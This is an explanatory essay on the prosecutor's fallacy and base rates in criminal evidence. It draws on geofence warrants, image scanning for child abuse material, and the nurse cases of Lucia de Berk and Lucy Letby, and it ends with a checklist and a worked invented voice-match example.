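Bauserman and others sued over the seizures. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that they could seek damages from the state for taking their property without a fair hearing. Three months later the two sides agreed to settle for $20 million, and the Court of Claims gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,000 people shared the money, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024), whereas the agency's review covered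 penalties against 49,910 people. The gap is partly due to a 2019 ruling that claimants had to act within six months of first losing property. The State of Michigan (2022) acknowledged that this ruling reduced the number who could be paid.

Cahoo's case went less well, because in 2023 a federal appeals court gave two of the agency's supervisors immunity (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). The judges held only that no earlier case had clearly forbidden the agency's questionnaires and notices, partly because the four remaining claimants had been able to appeal at several levels before losing any money. They did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional. The legal point is fair, but an appeal cannot correct a false match if the person does not know there is anything to appeal.

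### Every phone near a crime

Police with no suspect can use a geofence warrant to find out who was near the scene. The warrant orders a company to hand over data about every phone inside a boundary at a certain time. According to The Markup's *What Are Geofence Warrants?* (2020), American federal investigators first used one in 2016, and Google was soon receiving as many as 180 requests in a week.

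The warrant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) followed a typical procedure. After a robber took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019, police drew a circle with a 150-metre radius around the building. Google gave them anonymous locations for every phone recorded there within half an hour of the robbery. The police shortened the list, and Google showed them where the remaining phones had gone over two hours, inside and outside the circle. The police shortened the list again, and Google gave them three people's names.

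Being on the first list is weak evidence when the place was busy. Suppose there is an even chance that the offender carried a phone that Google recorded. The table shows the chance that a phone picked at random from the list is the offender's.

| Innocent phones inside the boundary | Chance that a given phone is the offender's, if it is on the list |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 9 | 5% |
| 99 | 0.5% |
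| 999 | 0.05% |

A lonely road at three in the morning might belong in the top row and a shopping street in the bottom row. If a man lives inside the boundary, his phone's presence there is almost no evidence against him, because it would probably have been there whether or not he committed the crime. Techdirt's *Reverse Warrant For Cell Site Location Info* points out that the boundaries often include blocks of flats and businesses, where police are likely to find people who just live or work nearby. People in heavily policed districts would also fall inside more boundaries than others, much as residents of a closely watched neighbourhood match more suspicious attributes.

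Zachary McCoy cycled in loops around his neighbourhood in Gainesville, Florida, and recorded the rides with an app that used Google's location services. In January 2020 Google emailed him that it would release his data to the police. His phone had been near a burglary during a ride in March 2019. The police had no witness, footage or forensic evidence against him. McCoy hired a lawyer before Google released his name, and the police dropped the matter.

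A man who rides the same loop for exercise passes the same houses repeatedly, so on a map he could look like a burglar choosing a target. A burglary at any of the many houses on his route could put him on a list, and the more often he rides, the more likely he is to be near one.

The Markup found no central record of the warrants, so nobody knows how often they lead police to the wrong person.

### One account, two phones

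Just after midnight on 14 March 2018, somebody in a white Honda shot Joseph Knight dead outside his apartment in Avondale, Arizona. Security cameras had filmed the car following Knight's bicycle but had not captured its number plate. The police obtained a warrant to identify devices that had travelled the same route as the car, and Google identified four accounts. One belonged to Jorge Molina, a 23-year-old warehouse worker who owned a white Honda. Someone using his account had searched for "shooting in Avondale" that night.

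Phoenix New Times' *Avondale Man Sues After Google Data Leads to Wrongful Arrest for Murder* reports that four officers arrested Molina at work in December. A detective told him that the police knew "one hundred percent, without a doubt" that his phone had been at the scene. The police did not know this, because Google had located only a device logged in to Molina's account. According to his lawsuit, his mother's former boyfriend was using an old phone of Molina's that was still logged in.

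The same man sometimes drove Molina's car. The police could have known this from records they had obtained in October, which showed that he had been caught driving it without a licence. 12 News' *Avondale police arrested wrong man in 2018 murder using Google data* mentions a traffic ticket that confirmed he drove the car.

An Avondale officer said the information "together combined" had given the police probable cause, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Suspect released in Joe Knight murder case; Avondale PD investigation continues*. This would have been good reasoning if the pieces of information had been independent. Suppose that one of the four account holders was the killer and that 1 person in 200 owns a white Honda. The prior odds that Molina was guilty would be 1 to 3, and the car evidence would multiply them by 200, making the probability of his guilt 98.5 percent.

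But somebody who had borrowed both Molina's phone and his car would also explain the location record, the internet search and the white Honda. The three pieces of evidence fitted that person just as well as they fitted Molina. If the two men were equally suspect before this evidence was considered, they would remain so afterwards, however rare white Hondas were.

Evidence of where Molina himself had been separated them. Text messages and Uber receipts showed that he had gone to the cinema with friends and then home with one of them. She said goodbye to him at about 12:11 a.m., when her taxi came. The shooting happened two miles away at 12:12. His lawsuit also says that the police had already seen a warning sign: on another date, Google had placed him in Scottsdale while he was using his debit card in a shop across town.

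The day after the arrest, a detective texted the prosecutor that Molina was very unlikely to be the killer, but Molina stayed in jail for six days and lost his job and his car. The police later said they had probable cause to arrest the other man, according to ABC15. If they are right, the search led them to the right household, and their mistake was to suspect the account's owner without asking who else used it.

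### *Chatrie v. United States*

Okello Chatrie was one of three people Google named after the Midlothian robbery. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area straight afterwards. This is stronger evidence than just being there, because fewer innocent people would arrive and leave at those times. But the police looked through everybody's movements for a suspicious route, so they had several chances to find one by accident. The police investigated further before a grand jury charged him.

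On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that police had conducted a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, when they acquired Chatrie's location data. Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The government had argued that a couple of hours of data was too little to count and that Chatrie had chosen to share it with Google. The court rejected both arguments. Google recorded a phone's position to within about 20 metres about every two minutes, and had repeatedly prompted users to turn the service on. Samuel Alito argued in dissent that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the data.

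The ruling did not abolish geofence warrants. The justices sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether this warrant was reasonable (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the ruling leaves open whether police had probable cause and whether the warrant was specific enough.

Lower courts will therefore have to consider how many innocent people are inside a search boundary. In 2020 Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Illinois, refused investigators a warrant for location data to find a thief of prescription drugs, even after they had narrowed their request. He saw no probable cause to collect data on people who happened to be nearby, though he did not think such warrants were always unconstitutional.

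Narrower limits on the area and time searched would reduce both false leads and intrusion. The circle in Midlothian covered about seven hectares. Halving its radius would cut the area to a quarter and, if phones were evenly spread, exclude three quarters of those belonging to innocent people. Searching a period shorter than an hour would exclude more. The police would also risk missing the offender, especially if his phone's recorded position was off by 20 metres or he had waited some way from the building.

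### Scanning private pictures

Technology companies look for child abuse material in the pictures people send or store, using two methods with very different error rates. One compares each picture with a list of images that people have already judged illegal. The software reduces a picture to a short code, called a hash, which changes little if somebody crops or resizes the picture. The other method uses a classifier, a program trained on examples, to judge whether a picture nobody has seen before shows abuse.

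The table uses invented rates for a billion innocent pictures, along with 1,000 known illegal images and 1,000 new ones.

| | Matching known images | Classifying new ones |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Innocent pictures flagged | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| Illegal pictures found | 950 | 800 |
| Share of flagged pictures that are illegal | 99.99% | 7% |

If someone adds an innocent picture to the list by mistake, matching will produce a false report every time somebody sends that picture. But a classifier has the harder task, because whether a picture of a naked child is abusive can depend on why somebody took it.

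In August 2022 Kashmir Hill described such a case in the New York Times. A San Francisco father, whom she called Mark, had photographed his young son's swollen groin in February 2021 because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. The doctor prescribed antibiotics. Google's software flagged the photographs, and the company closed Mark's account and reported him. The San Francisco police investigated and found that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore his account.

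Google has people review flagged pictures, but a reviewer who sees only the picture has no more information than the software about why Mark took it. The messages to the doctor provided independent evidence that cleared him.

### What "not criminal" means

American companies send reports of suspected child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes them to police around the world. The Irish police received 4,192 of these reports in 2020, according to figures published in 2022 by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group. The police confirmed 852 of them, or 20 percent, as child abuse material and classed 471, or 11 percent, as not being abuse material. The remaining two thirds were in neither group, so the unconfirmed 80 percent cannot all be counted as false matches.

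Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 205,700 reports in 2024 and considered 48 percent of them not criminally relevant under German law. That share is not a technical error rate. German law permits some intimate pictures that teenagers share with each other by consent, but American law may require a company to report them, so software that flags such a picture may have classified it correctly. Companies also often check a picture before they report it, so their classifiers may make many mistakes that the police never see. The police totals combine known and new images, so they cannot show how accurate the detection method for either kind is. A report of something that is not a crime can still bring an innocent person under investigation.

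The case for scanning is that it finds abused children whom nobody else is looking for. A known image can reveal someone who collects such material and may also be abusing a child, and a new image may show abuse that is still going on. Classifiers are therefore most valuable for finding new images, which is also where they are least accurate. The American centre said that in 2021 it had alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new victims. Hill found that the count included Mark's son, so not all of those children were victims, but even a much smaller number of real victims would be a strong reason to check the reports.

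European privacy law would ordinarily prevent companies from scanning private messages. In 2021 the EU gave them a temporary exemption, which it later extended to 3 April 2026. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent law that would let authorities order companies to scan for both known and new child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament's 2023 position would have limited these orders to people or groups already under reasonable suspicion. In November 2025 national governments agreed on a version without compulsory scanning. The Parliament's limit would reduce false reports the most, because a larger share of the people searched would be offenders, but it would also miss abusers whom nobody yet suspects.

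## What if the search also decides that there was a crime?

The police who searched phone locations in Midlothian might have picked the wrong man, but somebody had certainly robbed the credit union. In other searches, it is doubtful whether there was a crime. A mismatch in Michigan's wage records did not have to be fraud, and the photographs that Google reported in San Francisco were not abuse. A murder charge can raise the same doubt. If a hospital notices that many patients died while one nurse was on duty, it may be unclear whether anyone killed them. The pattern in the records then has to show both that someone killed the patients and that it was this nurse.

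Experts often describe such a pattern with a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance were at work. Treating it as the probability that chance *was* at work is the prosecutor's fallacy again. To judge between murder and chance, one has to use Bayes' rule, which weights each by how common it is:

P(murder | pattern) ÷ P(chance | pattern) = [P(pattern | murder) × P(murder)] ÷ [P(pattern | chance) × P(chance)]

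Even if chance would very rarely produce the pattern, chance may still be the likelier explanation, because murder is so rare.

### Sally Clark

In 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons. The paediatrician Roy Meadow had testified that the chance of two natural cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. This figure is the square of 1 in 8,543, an estimate of the chance of one such death. Squaring treats the two deaths as independent, as the multiplication in *Collins* did with its events. But brothers share genes and a home, so a family that has lost one baby may be much more likely than others to lose a second.

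The jury also needed to know how rare double murder is. Suppose a parent murders two babies in 1 family in 500 million. Even if Meadow's figure of 1 in 73 million were right, natural double deaths would outnumber double murders by about 7 to 1. If one cot death raised the chance of another to 1 in 500, the ratio would be more than 100 to 1. Medical evidence could shift these odds either way, but Meadow's figure was not the chance that Clark was innocent. The Court of Appeal quashed her convictions in 2003, after her lawyers learned that a pathologist had not disclosed laboratory results from one of the boys.

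### Murder, chance and everything else

*Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a 2022 report for the Royal Statistical Society by Green, Gill and colleagues, puts the prior odds that a given health worker is a serial killer at around one in millions. If the odds are 1 to 3 million, and a cluster of deaths is a million times more probable under murder than under chance, the probability of murder is only 25 percent.

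A striking cluster of deaths on a nurse's shifts can also have innocent explanations other than chance. The table compares three explanations for such a cluster, using invented numbers.

| Explanation | How common it is | Probability that it produces the cluster | Share of such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse is killing patients | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 | 1% |
| Something else links her shifts to deaths | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 99% |
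| Chance alone | Nearly always | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% |

An expert could truthfully tell the court that chance would almost never produce this cluster, and the nurse would still be 99 percent likely to be innocent.

Green and colleagues give examples of what the "something else" might be. In one hospital, doctors registered most deaths in the morning, when most nurses were on duty, so most full-time nurses there had more deaths during their shifts than outside them. In Toronto, a nurse was suspected after a cluster of baby deaths, but the cause may have been latex in new feeding tubes and bottles. On an English neonatal ward, a doctor recognised that deaths had begun to rise on the date the supplier of milk formula changed.

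A cluster can still be a good reason to investigate. Colleagues of the English doctor Harold Shipman noticed that unusually many of his patients were dying. Investigators later found altered wills, false medical records and evidence of lethal doses of sedatives, and a jury convicted him of 15 murders. Prosecutors in Maryland had no such evidence when they tried the nurse Jane Bolding in 1988. Fifty-seven cardiac arrests had occurred while she was the primary nurse, and no other nurse had more than five in comparable periods. A government epidemiologist put the probability of this happening by chance at 1 in 100 trillion. The judge excluded a confession that detectives had obtained by coercion, and then acquitted her because the state had shown only that she was present.

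### How the court got 1 in 342 million

Lucia de Berk was a nurse at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague. Her colleagues had gossiped for months about her troubled childhood and striking personality before a child in her care died suddenly in September 2001. The hospital at once called the death unexpected and picked out eight earlier deaths or resuscitations on her shifts as suspicious. Investigators then looked for more at the Red Cross Hospital, where she had also worked.

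The prosecutor asked Henk Elffers, a law psychologist and statistician, whether this could be coincidence. Elffers counted shifts and incidents on three wards. The table shows his data, with one misprinted total corrected, and the probabilities they imply.

| | Juliana | Red Cross, ward 41 | Red Cross, ward 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 1,029 | 366 | 339 |
| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 |
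| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Incidents on de Berk's shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Chance of at least that many | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 73 | 1 in 14 |

Elffers assumed that every shift was equally likely to have an incident, whoever was on duty. The chance that the first of the eight incidents at the Juliana fell on one of de Berk's shifts was then 142/1029. The chance that the next one did too was 141/1028, and so on down to 135/1022 for the last. Multiplying the eight fractions gives 1 in 9 million. Since any of the 27 nurses on the ward might have had such bad luck, he multiplied this by 27, which gives about 1 in 335,000. He then multiplied the results for the three wards together and got 1 in 342 million.

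Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008), two of whom had testified for the defence, show in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* why the last step is wrong. On each ward, a nurse with average luck has roughly an even chance of seeing at least as many incidents as she did. If she has worked on 20 wards, multiplying those chances gives about one in a million, so changing jobs makes her look guilty although nothing unusual has happened to her.

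Fisher's method, a standard technique, corrects for the number of results being multiplied. It gives about 1 in 1.6 million for Elffers's three results. That probability is 200 times his but still tiny, so the faulty multiplication was not the main problem.

The Juliana incidents had made people suspect de Berk, so they could not fairly test that suspicion. Meester and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with the Red Cross wards only, after correcting de Berk's shifts on ward 41 from one to three. She had been present at 6 of 19 incidents while working 61 of 675 shifts, which has a probability of 1 in 260. But she had worked mostly on ward 42, where incidents were about three times as frequent as on ward 41. Allowing for this raises the probability to 1 in 45. Meester and colleagues call this weak but independent confirmation that more incidents happened on her shifts than on other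 nurses' shifts, though it does not show why.

Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, kept all three wards but dropped the assumption that nurses are interchangeable. For example, nurses decide when to call a doctor, so a cautious nurse may report more incidents. At the average rate, an innocent nurse would average 3.13 incidents over de Berk's 201 shifts. If nurses' rates follow an exponential distribution, her chance of having 14 or more is (3.13/4.13)¹⁴, or 1 in 49.

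This is a lot of variation, though Gill and colleagues call it modest. Under their assumption, if two nurses are picked at random, there is a two in three chance that one has at least twice the other's rate. Nobody had measured how much nurses really differ, so neither 1 in 49 nor 1 in 342 million can be taken as the right answer. The gap between the two figures shows that the result depends almost entirely on an assumption Elffers had not checked.

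### Which nurses should count?

Elffers multiplied by 27 to try to allow for the other people who might have had a run of bad luck. Meester and colleagues compare this to asking how surprising it is that a man has won a lottery. One can calculate the chance that someone in his street, his city or the country would win, and nothing about the lottery determines which is right. De Berk's ward is like the street, but a statistician could equally well have multiplied by the number of nurses in the hospital or in the Netherlands.

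Among a large number of nurses, a striking cluster of deaths is almost certain to occur by chance. Suppose that an innocent nurse has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a run of deaths bad enough to look like murder. A country with 300,000 nurses would then have about three such runs a year, or 30 in a decade. If one murderous nurse per decade also had such a run, 30 of the 31 nurses with one would be innocent. Most of the 30 would never face a charge, because hospitals do not routinely compare every nurse's shifts with every death. But an investigation that starts from a cluster is likely to lead to one of these innocent nurses.

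Searching through dates can also turn up clusters that arose by chance. If 1,000 deaths fall at random over a year, the chance of eight or more on a particular day is under 1 percent, but the chance that at least one day has eight or more is about 93 percent.

### Choosing the incidents after choosing the nurse

None of these calculations can correct for a biased list of incidents. In an invented rota, four nurses work in pairs, and there are six collapses, one for each possible pair.

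| Collapse | Anna | Beth | Carol | Dina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | | |
| 2 | X | | X | |
| 3 | X | | | X |
| 4 | | X | X | |
| 5 | | X | | X |
| 6 | | | X | X |

Every nurse was present at three of the six collapses, so the collapses are not associated with any nurse. Suppose doctors suspect Anna. They look hard at collapses 1, 2 and 3 and find them inexplicable, but they accept an ordinary medical explanation for the other three. A chart of the suspicious collapses will show Anna at all three and each of her colleagues at only one. If the doctors had suspected Carol instead, they would have chosen 2, 4 and 6, and the chart would have incriminated Carol just as strongly.

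Something close to this happened to de Berk. According to *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021), several medical experts classified incidents as inexplicable, and therefore suspicious, explicitly because she had been present. *Data selection and confounding in the court case of Lucia de Berk* (2007) describes how investigators discarded events on other nurses' shifts. Gill and colleagues add that investigators relabelled some incidents without clear reasons, had no formal definition of an incident, and relied heavily on the memories of staff who knew what they were looking for.

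At the Juliana, the records listed eight incidents on de Berk's 142 shifts and none on the other 887. Gill and colleagues recalculated the 1 in 9 million figure, supposing that staff had forgotten a few incidents on those other shifts. With one forgotten incident, it would be 1 in 1.1 million, with four, 1 in 30,000, and with eight, 1 in 1,900. Even eight would mean that staff had forgotten an incident on less than 1 percent of those shifts.

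The hospital may not have had an unusual number of incidents, though Elffers assumed that it had. The ward had none in the year before the period he studied, but in the year before that it had even more than in the period itself. The hospital's director did not tell investigators about that earlier year because the ward had a different name then. Green and colleagues mention another innocent explanation for the recent rise, which is that managers had begun moving babies with genetic defects from intensive care to de Berk's ward at about the time she qualified for harder work.

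### De Berk's conviction and acquittal

In March 2003 a court sentenced de Berk to life in prison. The judges cited Elffers's calculations and called it "extremely improbable" that she had experienced all the incidents by coincidence. Meester and colleagues find the written judgment ambiguous, but report that the appeal judges clearly committed the prosecutor's fallacy while two of the authors were testifying. In 2004 the appeal court convicted de Berk of seven murders and three attempted murders.

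The appeal court said it had not relied on statistics, but it required convincing proof of only one or two murders. It treated the others as proven because so many incidents on one nurse's shifts were "very improbable". Gill and colleagues object that this kept the statistical argument while shielding it from scrutiny by statisticians.

Other evidence included toxic substances in two patients' blood and de Berk's diary, where she had written about a "compulsion". The econometrician Aart de Vos tried to combine all the evidence with Bayes' rule. He started with prior odds of guilt of 1 to 100,000 and multiplied them by likelihood ratios of 7,000 for the incidents, 50 for the toxicology, 5 for the diary, and one half for her never having confessed. This gave odds of 8.75 to 1, or about a 90 percent chance of guilt, which he thought too low for a conviction.

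Meester and colleagues rightly reply that de Vos could hardly justify these numbers, but his calculation still shows what the case depended on. Green and colleagues consider the toxicology weak. If its likelihood ratio is 1 instead of 50, the probability of guilt falls to 15 percent. The 7,000 for the incidents also depends on the list of incidents being correct.

Statisticians, doctors and other campaigners kept questioning the conviction. De Berk left prison in 2008 while the courts reconsidered her case, and in 2010 they acquitted her of every charge.

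### The Royal Statistical Society's advice

The 2022 report by Green and colleagues contains eight recommendations. The one that applies most directly to de Berk's case is that experts should not know facts irrelevant to their own question. A toxicologist can test a blood sample without knowing whether it came from the suspect's patient, and a pathologist can judge whether a death was suspicious without knowing who was on duty.

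An example in the report shows how much a small bias can matter. On an imaginary ward, 16 suspicious deaths occur in 15 days, 10 of them while one nurse is on duty. She works mostly mornings, when more patients die. An analysis that allows for this gives a p-value of 0.378, so her shifts look ordinary. If the analyst ignores the time of day, the p-value drops to 0.017. If investigators also count two extra deaths on her shifts and two fewer on other shifts, it drops to 0.0007.

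American pathologists have strongly opposed working blind in routine cases, because they think the circumstances of a death are always potentially relevant to its cause. This is reasonable when filling in a death certificate. In a trial, though, the court will hear separately that the suspect was on duty. If the pathologist has already used that fact to call the death suspicious, the court will count it twice.

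The report also recommends that a panel independent of both the suspect and the hospital guide the investigation. Managers know most about what else changed on a ward, but they may prefer to blame one nurse rather than their own staffing decisions. The suspect may not know what changed. When the judges asked de Berk to explain why so many patients had died, she could not, and independent experts found many possible reasons only after her conviction.

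The report also recommends that investigators consult professional statisticians, look for confounding factors before they infer a cause, and report the size of an effect along with its p-value. It recommends that experts explain to courts what a p-value means, that courts hear from independent statisticians when an investigation has been poor, and that lawyers and statisticians organise joint training.

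### Lucy Letby

Lucy Letby was a nurse in the neonatal unit of the Countess of Chester Hospital in north-west England. Juries convicted her of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others in 2015 and 2016, and she is serving 15 whole-life terms. Doctors, lawyers and statisticians are divided over her case.

At Lucy Letby's trial, the prosecution showed the jury a chart of 25 suspicious events and the 38 nurses who had worked on the unit. Letby was the only one present at all 25. The strength of this evidence depends on how investigators chose the events. Suppose an innocent nurse with Letby's hours had a 40 percent chance of being present at each event. The chance that she would be at all 25 is about 1 in 9 billion if doctors chose them without knowing the rota or whom their colleagues suspected, but 100 percent if they chose them because she was there. Prosecutors would also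 have had no reason to charge Letby over an event she had missed, so a chart of the charges alone would show her present at every event whether or not she was guilty.

*Critique of "Use of roster charts in the investigation and prosecution"* (Gill, 2026) is a critic's account of the selection. Gill also worked on the de Berk papers and the Royal Statistical Society's report. The hospital reportedly began with about 61 potentially suspicious events. Gill presumes that the doctors who chose them were the consultants who already suspected Letby. Dewi Evans, a retired paediatrician, then went through the records and identified events he thought were deliberate harm. Investigators compared these with the rota and, after some additions and revisions, had a list of 25 events.

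Evans's review came before the chart, which counts in the prosecution's favour if he did not know about the suspicions. But the police may already have been focusing on Letby. According to a speech in Parliament attacking the police, included in Westminster Brief's *Lucy Letby Case*, two consultants told officers at a meeting in May 2017 that she was the focus of suspicion.

Statisticians who criticise the chart disagree about what is wrong with it. John O'Quigley argued that another nurse could easily have had a similar chart. In his model, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one of 38 innocent nurses would be present at 25 or more of 61 events, and investigators could then have kept only the events that nurse attended. Gill rejects the model because the other 37 nurses' attendance varied much less than it requires. A shift needs only a few nurses with particular qualifications,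 so when one is working, others with similar qualifications tend to be off.

Gill's explanation is that the hospital gave Letby more of the shifts on which babies were likely to collapse, because of her qualifications and her willingness to fill in when the unit was short of staff. If so, her attendance resulted from how shifts were assigned and was not evidence of murder. Gill has not yet published the analysis that would test this. He also reproduces a graph by Peter Elston in which small changes in babies' birthweight and prematurity nearly reproduce the hospital's actual death rate. Because Elston adjusted the mix of babies in certain years, the graph shows that such changes could have caused the rise in deaths, but not that they did.

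The chart was only part of the prosecution's case. Brunel University's *Will Lucy Letby get a retrial?* argues that the medical evidence was what convicted her. Prosecution experts said that someone had injected air into babies' bloodstreams and that blood tests showed someone had given insulin to two of them. Prosecutors also pointed to confidential hospital papers that police had found in her home, and to a handwritten note that included the words "I am evil I did this". (Her notes also contained protests that she had done nothing wrong.)

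The insulin evidence is especially important because a blood test does not depend on who was on duty. If it is sound, there was a poisoner on the unit, and the prior odds of murder are no longer one in millions. The rota is then much better evidence, because the remaining question is which member of staff did it. If the tests do not show poisoning, the prosecution loses its clearest evidence that there was any crime. Private Eye, a magazine that has campaigned on the case, argues that new data about insulin may mean the judge misdirected the jury. In November 2026 Letby's lawyers asked for an urgent review of her convictions because of reported concerns about the clinical work of Peter Hindmarsh, a prosecution expert, and an alleged failure to disclose them, according to IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026).

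One eyewitness's account is also disputed. Ravi Jayaram, one of the consultants at the 2017 meeting, testified that he had found Letby standing over a deteriorating infant, Baby K, and that she had not called for help (de Wolfe, 2025, *Lucy Letby bombshell as new memo from sole medical witness*). In a May 2017 email to colleagues, he had apparently written that she had. The defence did not see the email until after Letby's conviction, according to Smith's *Why Lucy Letby’s legal team faces a herculean task*.

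Appeal judges twice refused Letby permission to appeal in 2024, LBC reports. An international panel of doctors has since argued that natural causes and poor care explain the babies' deaths and collapses. Her lawyers applied in February 2025 to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, and sent it more material throughout that year, according to its *Chair’s statement on Lucy Letby application review*.

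Two other decisions in 2026 have little bearing on whether Lucy Letby is guilty. In January prosecutors declined to bring further charges against her, and an independent review upheld their decision, according to Solicitor News' *CPS upholds decision not to bring further charges against Lucy Letby*. In September the judge leading a public inquiry found a "complete failure" to protect babies at the hospital (CBS News, *Some of nurse Lucy Letby's baby killings could have been prevented*). The inquiry took the convictions as its starting point and did not examine whether they were right.

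In July 2026 the commission directed the Metropolitan Police to look into one aspect of the original investigation, and the police opened a formal inquiry in August. The inquiry reportedly concerns an email from a key prosecution witness that differs from his evidence, according to Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at*. In early December the inquiry was still open, and the commission had not decided whether to send the case back to the Court of Appeal. If it does, the judges could uphold the convictions, quash them, or order a retrial.

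## How can the error be detected in a given case?

A lawyer, analyst or reporter can check for the prosecutor's fallacy with the case papers and some arithmetic, although reviewing a conviction can take years, as it has in Lucy Letby's case.

### Six things to check

A reader can detect the error by checking what a stated probability assumes. A random match probability is the chance that the defendant would match if he were not the source. "The chance that somebody else left the blood is 1 in 3 million" is instead a claim about who the source is, given the match, and no expert can work that out from the match alone. Phrases such as "anyone else" and "someone other than the defendant" are a warning sign. Open University's *Expert evidence and forensic science in the courtroom* explains that the DNA expert in Deen's case moved from giving a random match probability to giving the chance that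 someone else was the source, and that the judge repeated the mistake to the jury. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, but a second jury convicted Deen at a retrial without the error.

Some experts use words instead of numbers, so one has to ask what number the words stand for. On a scale based on European guidance, "strong support" means a likelihood ratio between 1,000 and 10,000. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* reports that the ratios researchers measured for face comparisons were modest compared with the phrases on such scales.

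Next, ask how many records the computer searched, how many results it returned, and how many of those somebody examined. The number of records determines how many innocent people could match by chance. The number of results gives a minimum for how many did: if twelve people match a trace that one person left, at least eleven are innocent. The number examined shows how many chances an examiner or witness had to make a mistake, and whether anyone looked at the other candidates. (Vanderplas and colleagues urge examiners to report their comparisons for the same reason.)

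The next step is to estimate the expected number of chance matches, using a false positive rate for traces of similar quality, and to ask whether the target has to be in the data at all. If a door opens only with a staff card, the card records must include whoever used it. A file of previously arrested people may not include a burglar. The share of people convicted in solved cases who were already on file gives a rough idea of how often such a file includes the offender. This estimate will be too high if the police solved many of those cases by searching the same file.

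Checking a case for the error involves listing the evidence that did not depend on the search. An item depended on the search if an innocent person picked out by the search would be more likely than other innocent people to have it against him. For example, an innocent man selected by a face search is more likely than other innocent men to be picked from a line-up, but no more likely to have used his bank card near the crime.

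One way to detect the error is to look for contrary evidence that somebody has left out. The application for Robert Dillon's arrest warrant allegedly omitted the search that had failed to find his vehicles. It helps to ask for the result of every check, including those that found nothing, because multiplying only the likelihood ratios that favour guilt exaggerates the probability of guilt, even if each ratio is accurate.

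Finally, it matters when someone chose the threshold, the features to compare, or the list of suspicious events. If they chose after a suspect had emerged, they may have fitted the pattern to the suspect, as investigators did with the incidents in Lucia de Berk's case. Dated notes, such as a record of the features an examiner marked on a fingerprint before seeing any candidate, can settle which came first.

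### An invented case

A man telephones a bank, answers the security questions in a customer's name, and moves $40,000 to another account. The bank has recorded the call. A detective later writes this report:

> Voice analysis identified the caller as Martin Hale. The chance of a false match is 1 in 100,000. I listened to both recordings and confirmed the match. The clerk who took the call picked Hale's voice out of six. Hale has a criminal record.

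The figure of 1 in 100,000 is only the software's false positive rate, and it doesn't make Hale almost certainly guilty. According to the search log, the software compared the call with recordings of 500,000 convicted prisoners and former prisoners, and six of them passed a threshold the police had set in advance. The detective went through the six in file order, starting with Hale, and stopped when the clerk picked him, so nobody examined the other five.

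Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the caller is on file, and that the software flags him 80 percent of the time when he is. In 1,000 searches like this one, it would flag the real caller 400 times. It would also flag about five innocent people per search, or 5,000 in all. The probability that a flagged person is the caller is therefore 400 out of 5,400, or 7.4 percent.

The rest of the report hardly changes this. Hale's criminal record adds nothing, because everyone on file has one. The detective and the clerk both judged a voice that the software had selected because it resembled the caller's. If the clerk would pick the real caller 80 percent of the time and an innocent sound-alike 60 percent of the time, her choice raises the probability only to 9.6 percent. The detective was also ready to try the next name if she rejected Hale. With five innocent sound-alikes on the list, she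 had about a 99 percent chance of picking at least one if he played her all of them.

Now suppose the police find one independent piece of evidence. Three hours after the call, somebody withdrew part of the money from a cash machine in a town 60 miles from Hale's home, and Hale's own bank card records show that he bought petrol in that town within the same hour. Assume that the real caller would leave a record like this only half the time, perhaps because he sometimes pays in cash or sends an accomplice, and that 1 in 200 innocent people on file would leave one by coincidence. Of the 400 callers, 200 would have such a record, and so would 25 of the 5,000 innocent people. The probability that Hale is the caller rises to 200 out of 225, or 89 percent.

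These inputs are guesses, so the next step is to change them one at a time. The likelihood ratio of the petrol purchase is 0.5 ÷ 0.005, or 100.

| Input | Range tried | Probability from the search alone | Probability with the petrol purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs as above | | 7.4% | 89% |
| False positive rate | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | 0.8% to 44% | 44% to 99% |
| Chance that the caller is on file | 10% to 90% | 1.6% to 13% | 62% to 94% |
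| Chance that the software flags him if he is | 50% to 95% | 4.8% to 8.7% | 83% to 90% |
| Likelihood ratio of the purchase | 10 to 1,000 | 7.4% | 44% to 99% |

The false positive rate and the strength of the purchase evidence matter most, and equally, because the table allows for a tenfold error in either direction for each. But the search log nearly rules out both extremes of the false positive rate. At 1 in a million, five or more innocent people would match in only about one search in 6,000. At 1 in 10,000, about 50 innocent people would match, and a list of only six would almost never occur. Anyone who has the log should therefore focus mainly on the purchase evidence and find out how often innocent people pass through that town.

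They should also look at the other five people. If one of them had bought something in the same town in the same hour, the probability that Hale was the caller would fall from 89 to 48 percent.

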